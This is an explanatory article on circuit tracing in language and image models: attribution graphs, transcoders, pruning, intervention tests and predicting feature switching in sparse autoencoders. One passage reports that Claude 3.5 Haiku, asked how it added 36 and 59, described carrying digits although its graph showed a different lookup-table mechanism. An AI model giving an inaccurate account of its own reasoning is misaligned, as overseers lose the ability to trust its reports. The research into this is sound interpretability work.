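*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in this form. Any encoder and decoder biases add a constant. For instance, suppose a feature receives 1.4 from an earlier feature, 0.3 from a token and −0.2 from an error. Its pre-activation is the sum, 1.5. If its JumpReLU threshold is 1, it activates at 1.5. Without the 1.4, the sum would be 0.1 and the feature would be off.

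One backward pass from a node gives all the arrows into it, so the compute needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. For longer prompts, researchers can save time by starting at the logits and tracing back only from the nodes that matter most.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", making the acronym NDAG. A feature that promotes "DA" in acronyms receives its two largest contributions from features for "digital" and "analyses". The third largest comes from a reconstruction error, which has no arrows into it, so the explanation of that contribution stops there.

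### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest published graph is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. Addition is convenient to study because Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which ones activated each feature at the equals sign. On a grid with one number along each axis, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 appears as stripes, and a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band.

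The graph contains separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the main steps, and the companion diagram by Ameisen and colleagues fills in the features for the first number:

| Step | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| First number | ends in 6 | near 30 |
| Second number | ends in 9 | near 59 |
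| What to add | a number ending in 9 | a number near 57 |
| Lookup table | ends in 6 + ends in 9 | near 36 + near 60 |
| Sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

The features for the two numbers are active at the numbers themselves, and attention carries their output to the equals sign, where most of the calculation takes place. The last-digit path activates a lookup-table feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, which contributes to a feature for sums that end in 5. The other path gives a sum near 92. Neither result determines the answer alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Both paths contribute to a feature for sums ending in 95, and together these features raise the logit for "95".

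The full diagram also has an even rougher path, with a lookup-table feature for a number near 40 plus one near 50.

The lookup tables may look like an unnecessary detour, but the sum rule explains why the model can't go straight from the numbers to their sum. If a feature's input comes only from separate features for the two numbers, its pre-activation is

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The rule means that

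h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. If both values on the left are above the feature's threshold, then at least one on the right must be as well. The feature would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is 4 or 6.

A lookup-table feature avoids this problem by detecting one combination of digits. If a 6 in the first number and a 9 in the second each add 1 to the feature's input, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then receive input from several such features.

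Experiments on the original model largely supported the graph. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That would be the right answer if both numbers ended in 9. But if the model were using the remaining last digit for both numbers, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91.

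When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 in that conversation had the same kinds of lookup-table and sum features as the graph for the shorter prompt, with no sign of the carrying procedure.

The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

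Naming the features was difficult even in this simple domain. Using only ordinary text examples, Ameisen and colleagues first mistook the lookup-table feature for one for sums ending in 5. The wrong name would not have changed the graph's arithmetic, but the explanation would have left out a step.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them by manipulating it. Ameisen and colleagues consider this account complementary to their own, since both involve a number's size and its remainder after division by numbers such as 10. But they also found features that don't fit the helix well, such as one for numbers that start with 95, and they acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up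 the calculation.

### Pruning

A complete graph is too large to read, because around a hundred or more features are active at each token position and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and arrows that most influence the answer.

To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If a logit receives +3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If P receives equal amounts from two other features, each has a share of 0.5 in P and an influence of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 on the logit through P. With all the shares in a matrix S, the total influence over paths of every length is

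S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the method keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the logits. It then keeps the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the arrows.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logits that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, averaged over all nodes with more weight on influential ones.

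Completeness and replacement scores can differ considerably. On a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", with "telephone" as the next word, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Longer paths would explain much of the gap between completeness and replacement. If 80% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, the share is 64% two steps back and 41% four steps back.

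Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes now count as errors. The following figures are for a prompt in which the model completes another acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read, but raises the share of important inputs left unexplained from 13% to 30%. After the cut, the arrows into a feature add up to its pre-activation only if the removed contributions are kept as a remainder.

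Measuring influence by absolute value also ignores cancellation. If two features contribute +5 and −5 to the same node, their combined effect on it is zero, yet both count as highly influential and leave a much smaller share for the node's other inputs. Pruning can therefore keep this pair and drop a feature with a smaller contribution that helped activate the node.

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers also group similar features by hand. In the acronym example, three features responded to different forms of the word "digital", but only the initial D mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The short path for 36 + 59 came from this kind of selection. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

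### Open tools and other kinds of model

Researchers outside Anthropic have since adopted the method. The open-source library Circuit-Tracer calculates and prunes attribution graphs. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) combine it with tools for training cross-layer transcoders in *CLT-Forge*. They trained one for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores on the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts are different, so this doesn't show that their features are better.

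Training still minimizes reconstruction error, which improves the graphs only indirectly. When Draye and colleagues trained directly on the replacement score, the results were unstable. They also note that few studies have used cross-layer transcoders. One is Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which tests them on a number-comparison task in GPT-2 Small because earlier work had already mapped the circuit for that task.

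Yang and colleagues extended the method to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text. The model turns each image into 256 tokens that pass through the same layers as the text tokens, so image tokens can have features and arrows too. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer and allowed 48 active features per token. They found that features combining appearance with meaning appeared only in the higher layers. Their tests are weaker evidence about Gemma itself, because they changed features in a version of the model whose MLPs were replaced by transcoders and judged the effects by inspecting the outputs.

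Image generators need more adjustment. FLUX.1 starts from noise and produces a picture over several steps, with separate streams for the image and the prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders that also receive the number of the current step. Each graph explains a single feature at one position and step, such as a feature for a cat's eyes, instead of the whole picture. Their sum rule makes the constant explicit:

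h − b = Σ A

where b collects the biases and other fixed terms. A typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes, and building one could take 40 minutes on an H100. Adding up each feature's contributions over all positions cut the number of nodes about tenfold, although contributions that cancel between positions then disappear from view.

Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to correct colour priors, the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour when the prompt asks for another. People who didn't know which features had been changed compared the pictures. With the same limit on changes, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The graphs covered only 16 of the model's 57 blocks, but the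 rest of the model ran normally, so these effects had to persist through all the later layers to appear in the picture.

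## Do the predicted contributions match what the model does when features are changed?

The error terms force the local replacement model to match the original model on the prompt it was built for. But the two models can compute the same values in different ways, and then respond differently when an intermediate value changes. Researchers therefore judge the replacement model's mechanistic faithfulness by comparing how both models respond to such changes.

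Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor expansion, an approximation that is exact at one point and gets worse further away. The comparison is a little generous. A first-order Taylor expansion also has the correct slope at that point, while the error terms guarantee only the correct value. The earlier example of x² shows the difference:

| Version | Value at x = 2 | Slope at x = 2 | Value at x = 2.1 | Value at x = 3 |
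|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x² | 4 | 4 | 4.41 | 9 |
| Taylor expansion, 4 + 4(x − 2) | 4 | 4 | 4.40 | 8 |
| One feature plus error, 1.5x + 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.15 | 5.5 |

The Taylor expansion is nearly right for a small change. The replacement captures less than half of the change however small it is.

### A feature the original doesn't have

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, shows how a transcoder can go wrong when the true mechanism is simple. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which two ReLU neurons per number can do exactly:

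abs(xᵢ) = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, had a 1 in its first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

This feature activates on p and writes all three 1s. The original layer has no special mechanism for p, but the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The amount the transcoder memorized depended on the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength.

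Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, and the transcoder's other features stay off. On p, the new feature has an activation of 1 and gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1). If the third input falls to 0.9, the original gives (1, 1, 0.9), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder's contributions would wrongly suggest that the first output depends on the third input.

This problem affects SAEs less because they describe only what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder also implies something about how the layer computes its output. Olah points out that a transcoder's room for error is limited because it has to match the true values after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program.

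### Steps that a cross-layer feature can hide

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because a feature in an early layer can write directly to a later layer's output. It can therefore get every layer's values right without capturing how one layer depends on another.

This may have happened with the Copenhagen and Denmark features, which reinforced each other only in the per-layer graph. Suppose a Copenhagen signal of 1 activates a Denmark signal in the original model, and the Denmark signal then adds 0.5 to the Copenhagen signal. A cross-layer feature could write both the 1 and the later 0.5 itself:

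| | Final Copenhagen signal | After suppressing Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ameisen and colleagues accept that leaving out a real loop of this kind would make the cross-layer transcoder unfaithful. But they also see an advantage in cross-layer features, which reduce the risk that a single missing feature in a long chain of per-layer features can make it impossible to trace the signal back to the prompt.

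*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. But removing the original network's only second-layer neuron stops it from computing the answer. A per-layer transcoder did learn the second step.

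The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder directions, and four directions of equal length have a combined length only twice that of one. Writing to three more layers can therefore add less to the penalty than activating a new feature in each of them.

The same work compares the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B as the model recites the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" near the end of a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, so that graph made the prediction look like pure memorization. This evidence is weaker than the toy network result because nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma.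 A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

### Low error with the wrong parts

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories as a middle ground between toy networks and real language models. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. These neurons are fairly easy to interpret, so they can serve as the correct answer when testing a transcoder.

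The researchers gave a transcoder the same number of features as the MLP has neurons and the same limit of 8, so it could have copied the MLP exactly. Its normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01. They compared each neuron's output vector with the closest decoder direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.709, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE trained on the MLP's output did worse, averaging 0.465.

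A transcoder can evidently reconstruct an MLP very well without recovering its parts. But the average counts every neuron equally, while reconstruction error mostly reflects the neurons that are active often, so the transcoder may have recovered those neurons much better than the rarely active ones.

Ordinary models have no known correct answers to check against, but researchers can compare slopes. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it replaces in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Features that closely match a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this agreement. The remaining features alone reached a similarity of only about 0.05.

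In two open-source cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most strongly to later layers also tended to be the least similar to any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. They compared only slopes, so their results don't show the effect of a large change to a feature.

A similarity of 0.3 is low, but the ideal may be below 1. Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons, activating it also switches on small slopes for the other features those neurons help represent. A good transcoder should leave out these small slopes.

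Training can nevertheless push the slopes closer together. Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the absolute-value model, this removed the memorized feature but slightly distorted some of the others. A transcoder can also satisfy this term without achieving its purpose, by using features that have large weights but barely activate. Such features change the slopes with little loss of sparsity.

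### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct test of an attribution graph is to change a feature in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. If researchers do this for a cross-layer feature by subtracting its decoder directions one layer at a time while the model runs, they may count its effect twice. The change at layer 2 may already alter the MLP's output at layer 3, where they would also subtract the feature's contribution.

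Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from the original run, change the feature's contribution to them across a chosen range of layers, and rerun the model with the results held fixed. Layers after the range respond normally, except that attention patterns keep their original values.

On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph from its own layer through two layers later and measured how much each downstream feature changed, as a share of its original activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. Relatively few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

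A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 0.72 means the graph ranks pairs of features fairly well by how strongly they interact. It doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right. It also doesn't test whether one feature raises or lowers another, because influence scores have no sign and the researchers used the absolute value of each change.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a larger test, on graphs that connect features across whole turns of a conversation. In 36,000 interventions, the researchers added a source feature's decoder direction at every token of a turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. They report that these changes agreed substantially with the graphs' arrows. They tested only the 40 strongest arrows in each graph, and weaker ones may be less reliable.

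*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested how well the standard graph predicts the size of effects on the logits, using one task and one pair of SAEs. Over 4,893 changes to single features, the graph's predictions were off by 0.146 on average, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change at all. The graph therefore removed less than 40% of the error, partly because changing one feature can switch others on or off, which the next section covers.

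### How errors grow over several layers

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same intervention on the replacement and original models at a single token position, then compared how the two models' internal activations changed at each later layer. Some interventions altered an earlier feature, while others added a feature's encoder direction or a random direction to the residual stream.

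One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, predicting no change would give an error of 1, and a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even if its size were ideal. The replacement's error is close to that minimum, so most of the error after one layer comes from getting the direction of the change wrong.

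The errors compound over more layers. The direction of the predicted change gets gradually worse, while its size can become completely wrong, possibly because of the fixed normalization denominators. Since these denominators don't grow with the change, nothing in the local replacement model limits such errors. If it overestimated a change by 20% at every layer, the predicted change would be about six times too large after ten layers.

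Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLPs' outputs more accurately, but their responses to changes were about as faithful in direction or slightly less so, and the errors in size grew faster. Lower reconstruction error therefore isn't reliable evidence of greater faithfulness.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower normalized error after one layer, but in the largest version their error accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer features may help limit this accumulation because they allow shorter paths through the replacement model.

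### Choices that make a test easier to pass

These results look worse than those of the case studies, in which changing features usually had the expected effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy. Several aspects of the case studies make such effects more likely.

The researchers usually changed several related features together, because many features in a graph seem to share one role and removing only one may do little. They checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single cross-layer feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features per graph had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. However, even if changing a whole group has the expected effect, that doesn't confirm the individual arrows within the group.

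The researchers also pushed features below zero rather than only removing them. Multiplying an activation by −1 changes it by twice its original value. On the acronym prompt, this had only a minor effect for a single-feature group that promotes the letter A. Multiplying by −5, a change of six times the original activation, had a larger effect. The researchers suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. However, features don't normally take negative values, so such a test goes well beyond what happens in the model on ordinary text.

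For each group, the researchers also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one that reduced the answer's logit most. The largest of several results tends to overstate the typical effect.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also makes the direct effects in a graph almost certain to appear. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises a logit. Suppressing A removes its vector from the stream, and B reads the stream through the same linear path that the researchers used to calculate the arrow from A to B, so a fall in B is nearly guaranteed. The results for C and the logit are the informative ones because they depend on how the original MLPs respond.

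Some case studies pass tests that they could easily have failed. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' graph has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from Jordan's name and one from the word "sport". Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but affected the other path much less. If the two paths had been one, suppressing either should have disrupted both.

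### Labelled groups against random ones

A control shows how often a test would succeed if the graph's labels were meaningless. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder. They automatically grouped the features in each graph by how they responded to a few related prompts. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the groups included ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

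They then tried to swap one answer for another by suppressing the groups for the original entity and amplifying those for a target entity. For example, they might amplify the features for Texas and Austin and suppress those for another state and its capital. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the target answer.

Birardi and Paulo used two controls. One changed the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers, excluding features from the labelled groups. The other changed the features with the greatest influence in the graph, whatever their labels, until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. The success rates were:

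| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The first column overstates how well a single planned intervention would work. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups and searched for the best amplification strength, starting from a factor of 20. Their default, changing all three kinds of group, worked best in only 15% of the state-capital pairs. But they also searched for the best result in the controls, so the search alone can't explain the gap.

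Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let the attention patterns change. This makes a success more convincing, because no effect is automatic.

In a separate comparison with Dallas as the target, the most influential features succeeded in at most 6 of 49 swaps, even when their total influence was greater than that of the labelled groups. The labelled groups succeeded in 40 swaps, and groups labelled by a person succeeded in 38. Influence scores may show which features matter to an answer, but knowing what a feature represents is much more useful for replacing that answer with a particular alternative.

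The experiment supports the labels more than the arithmetic. A swap can succeed even if every arrow in the graph has the wrong size.

### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues defend their graphs as a way to generate hypotheses about mechanisms that are worth testing in the original model. On this view, a graph is useful if enough of these hypotheses pass the tests, even if it doesn't predict the effect of every possible change.

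*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues that a graph in which a Texas feature becomes active before the model answers "Austin" is a hypothesis, and becomes a finding only when someone intervenes. The intervention still uses the transcoder's features, but the original model produces the effect.

This defence depends on reporting the failures along with the successes. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs for their image model and, before knowing whether the intervention would work, kept the ones that suggested a testable hypothesis.

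An intervention can show that an arrow in a graph is wrong, but researchers can't test a step that the graph omits, such as the second layer of the XOR network. Comparing graphs from different transcoders can help find these missing steps. In the MIT licence example, the per-layer graph included verb features that were missing from the cross-layer graph, so the researchers could then test them in Gemma.

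## What happens when changing one feature switches others on or off?

Changing one feature alters the pre-activations of later features, and some of these may cross the cutoff for being active. An attribution for one input usually lists only the features that are active on that input, and researchers who use the attribution to predict the effect of a change usually assume that the same features will stay active.

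The earlier worked example contained a mild case, in which removing a feature pushed a ReLU neuron below zero. The size of the mistake depends on the activation rule. In each row below, the change lowers a later feature's pre-activation by 0.2:

| Rule | Pre-activation | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 → −0.1 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.1 → −0.1 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 | 2.1 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 0 | 2.1 → 1.9 |
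| TopK with k = 1 and another feature at 2.9 | 3.0 → 2.8 | 3.0 → 0 | 3.0 → 2.8 |

Under ReLU, an activation shrinks gradually to zero, so a small change in the pre-activation can cause only a small error in the prediction. Under JumpReLU, the activation drops abruptly from the threshold to zero. Under TopK, the activation also drops abruptly, and another feature becomes active in its place. The other feature now has the highest pre-activation, so its activation jumps from 0 to 2.9 even though its pre-activation has not changed. The prediction leaves this feature at zero.

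### Selecting the active features again

Karl Li measured how often such switches happen in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026). A feature's margin is how far its pre-activation must move, with all others held fixed, before the feature switches on or off. If θₖ is the kth highest pre-activation, the margin of feature t under TopK is

μₜ = hₜ − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) if t is active

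μₜ = hₜ − max(θₖ, 0) if t is inactive

In the TopK example, the active feature has a margin of 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1 and the inactive one has a margin of −0.1. Under ReLU, the margin is the pre-activation, and under JumpReLU it is the pre-activation minus the threshold.

Li compared two ways of predicting what happens when a researcher multiplies the activation of an earlier feature s by α, where α = 0 removes the feature. Both start from the same estimate of how each later pre-activation changes:

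Δhₜ = (α − 1) fₛ Wₜₛ

Here Wₜₛ is the slope of t's pre-activation with respect to the activation of s, calculated on the original input through the whole transformer layer between them. The standard prediction adds these changes only to the features that were already active:

f̂ₜ = fₜ + Δhₜ if t was active, and 0 otherwise

The other method, which Li calls the margin graph, adds the changes to every pre-activation and then applies the TopK rule again:

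f̂ = TopK(h + Δh)

Li proved that the margin prediction is exact if the layer is affine along the change, meaning that its output moves in a straight line and in proportion to the change. The estimated pre-activations then equal the true ones, so applying the true rule to them gives the true activations. The proof assumes that no two pre-activations are tied. Any error in the prediction therefore comes from the layer's curvature.

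The standard prediction has no such guarantee. Even in an affine layer, its relative error is at least the square root of the fraction of the squared change that comes from newly active features. If that fraction is 33%, the relative error is at least 0.57.

### How often features switch

Li tested pairs of SAEs, one on the residual stream after a layer and the other after the next layer. Five were public TopK pairs for Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and a version of Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated text. Each of these SAEs has 32,768 features and allows 16 or 32 to be active at a time. Li also used a public ReLU pair and trained more TopK pairs. At 512 token positions, Li removed each active feature in turn, and also tried halving it and reducing it by 10%.

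On the public TopK pairs, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next SAE in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Their activations typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their pre-activations. Reducing a feature by only 10% switched others on or off in 19–25% of cases.

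The next table gives the median relative error of the predicted changes in activation. An error of 0 is perfect, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| SAEs | Removal, standard | Removal, margin | 10% cut, standard | 10% cut, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
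| Deduplicated Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Deduplicated Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard prediction looks accurate for a 10% cut partly because the table gives medians, and most cuts of that size don't switch any features on or off. The last two rows use the same model and layers, but the standard prediction's error after a removal is ten times larger with TopK than with ReLU. ReLU features also switched in 69% of removals, but those switches accounted for only 5% of the squared change because a ReLU activation is near zero when it switches on or off. The two sets of SAEs were also trained differently, so the activation rule may not explain the whole gap.

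Li did not test JumpReLU SAEs. This matters for attribution graphs because the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU. Feature activations in these transcoders can jump suddenly, but each feature has its own threshold, so one feature switching off does not automatically switch another on.

That competition explains much of the improvement under TopK. When Li adjusted every pre-activation but kept the old cutoff, the median error on the main Pythia-70M pair, pooled over the three sizes of change, was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin prediction. In the TopK example, the old cutoff is 3.0, so the feature at 2.9 would wrongly stay off.

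A feature's margin and its predicted change together predict whether it will switch on much better than either does alone. Li compared several methods for picking out the newly active features, using the true number of such features. On the main pair, picking the features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and picking those with the largest predicted increase was right only 2.6% of the time. Most features are so far below the cutoff that even a large increase leaves them inactive. Ranking features by predicted pre-activation, which combines the two measures, was right 85% of the time.

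### Which predictions to trust

The estimates get worse for larger changes because the slopes themselves change. If v is the change to the earlier layer's activation and L limits how fast the slopes can vary along it, the error in a feature's pre-activation is at most

½ ‖eₜ‖ L ‖v‖²

where eₜ is the feature's encoder direction. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the possible error. A prediction that a feature will be on or off is safe if its predicted margin is larger than the possible error in its own pre-activation plus the largest possible error among the features on the other side of the cutoff.

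Li used this as a practical test, estimating L from three points along each change and rejecting very large changes. After changes to single features, the test accepted 59–87% of the predictions, and none of the accepted ones was wrong. Most of these were easy cases, since nearly all features are inactive. For features predicted to be active, the test accepted only 32–57% of the predictions. Three points also can't guarantee that L holds along the whole path.

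Removing several features together makes a larger change, so the margin prediction also becomes less accurate. On the main pair, its error was 0.347 when Li removed two features and 0.670 when Li removed all 16 active features. The standard prediction's error for all 16 was slightly lower, at 0.631. Integrated gradients at five points, followed by a new selection, reduced the error for all 16 to 0.124.

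### Better features, worse predictions of the output

The margin prediction therefore seems likely to be better at predicting the model's output too. Li tested this on Pythia-70M with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li replaced the feature activations at layer 4 with the predicted ones, kept the reconstruction error unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. Li then measured the change in the difference between the two verbs' logits.

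The table puts the two errors given earlier, for the standard prediction and for no change, beside those for three other sets of activations. Li counted only changes that had a large enough true effect:

| Activations inserted at layer 4 | Average error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard prediction plus random features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the change | 0.269 |
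| Margin prediction | 0.285 |

The margin prediction was almost twice as far off as the standard one. Even inserting the true activations gave a worse prediction than assuming no change, so inaccurate feature predictions can't be the main cause of the error.

The cause is the old reconstruction error. To see why, suppose a layer's activation is (3.0, 2.9), and its SAE has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one of which can be active. An earlier change lowers the first entry by 0.2:

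| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's activation | (3.0, 2.9) | (2.8, 2.9) | (−0.2, 0) |
| Reconstruction from features | (3.0, 0) | (0, 2.9) | (−3.0, 2.9) |
| Reconstruction error | (0, 2.9) | (2.8, 0) | (2.8, −2.9) |

The layer's output barely changes, but the SAE switches from one feature to the other, so its reconstruction changes completely. The reconstruction error changes by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction.

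Suppose a researcher keeps the old error, (0, 2.9). The standard prediction has the wrong active feature and gives a reconstruction of (2.8, 0), but adding the old error gives (2.8, 2.9), which is exactly right. The margin prediction correctly gives a reconstruction of (0, 2.9), but adding the old error gives (0, 5.8), which counts the second entry twice because it was already in the error.

The imbalance is smaller in real SAEs but still considerable. In the public TopK pairs, features switching on or off changed the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the layer's activation changed. For the ReLU pair, the ratio was only 0.045. When Li inserted both the true activations and the new reconstruction error, the model's output changed exactly as it should.

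Double counting may also explain why the features that the margin prediction switched on raised the error more than random ones did, since random directions are less likely to repeat something already in the error. When Li added only the switched-on features to the standard prediction, the error rose from 0.146 to 0.247, compared with 0.185 for the same number of random features.

These output results come from one task and one pair of SAEs. Li planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence, but Pythia-70M was too poor at it. But the cancellation follows from the definition of the reconstruction error, so it should occur wherever a TopK SAE switches features after a small change. The local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues also holds its error terms fixed, and could similarly count a contribution twice if a change switches on a feature whose output was already in the error.

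### Predicting across two layers

The same problem appears when a prediction passes through an SAE on its way to a later layer. Li removed, halved or slightly reduced features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted the activations of features at layer 5. Some methods first converted the change at layer 4 into features and passed only their reconstruction onward:

| What passes through layer 4 | Median relative error at layer 5 |
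|---|---|
| Features from the standard prediction | 0.884 |
| Features from the margin prediction | 0.999 |
| True feature activations | 0.996 |
| Estimated change in the residual stream | 0.053 |
| True change in the residual stream | 0.029 |

Passing only the features to the next layer was hardly better than predicting no change, even when their activations were exactly right, because the next layer also receives the change in the reconstruction error. Li therefore recommends working in the residual stream until the last layer and converting to features only there.

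Calculating a slope through both layers solves the prediction problem. The slope measures how much a feature at layer 3 affects one at layer 5, but it doesn't show which features at layer 4 carried the effect, which researchers often want to learn from a graph.

### When to run the model again

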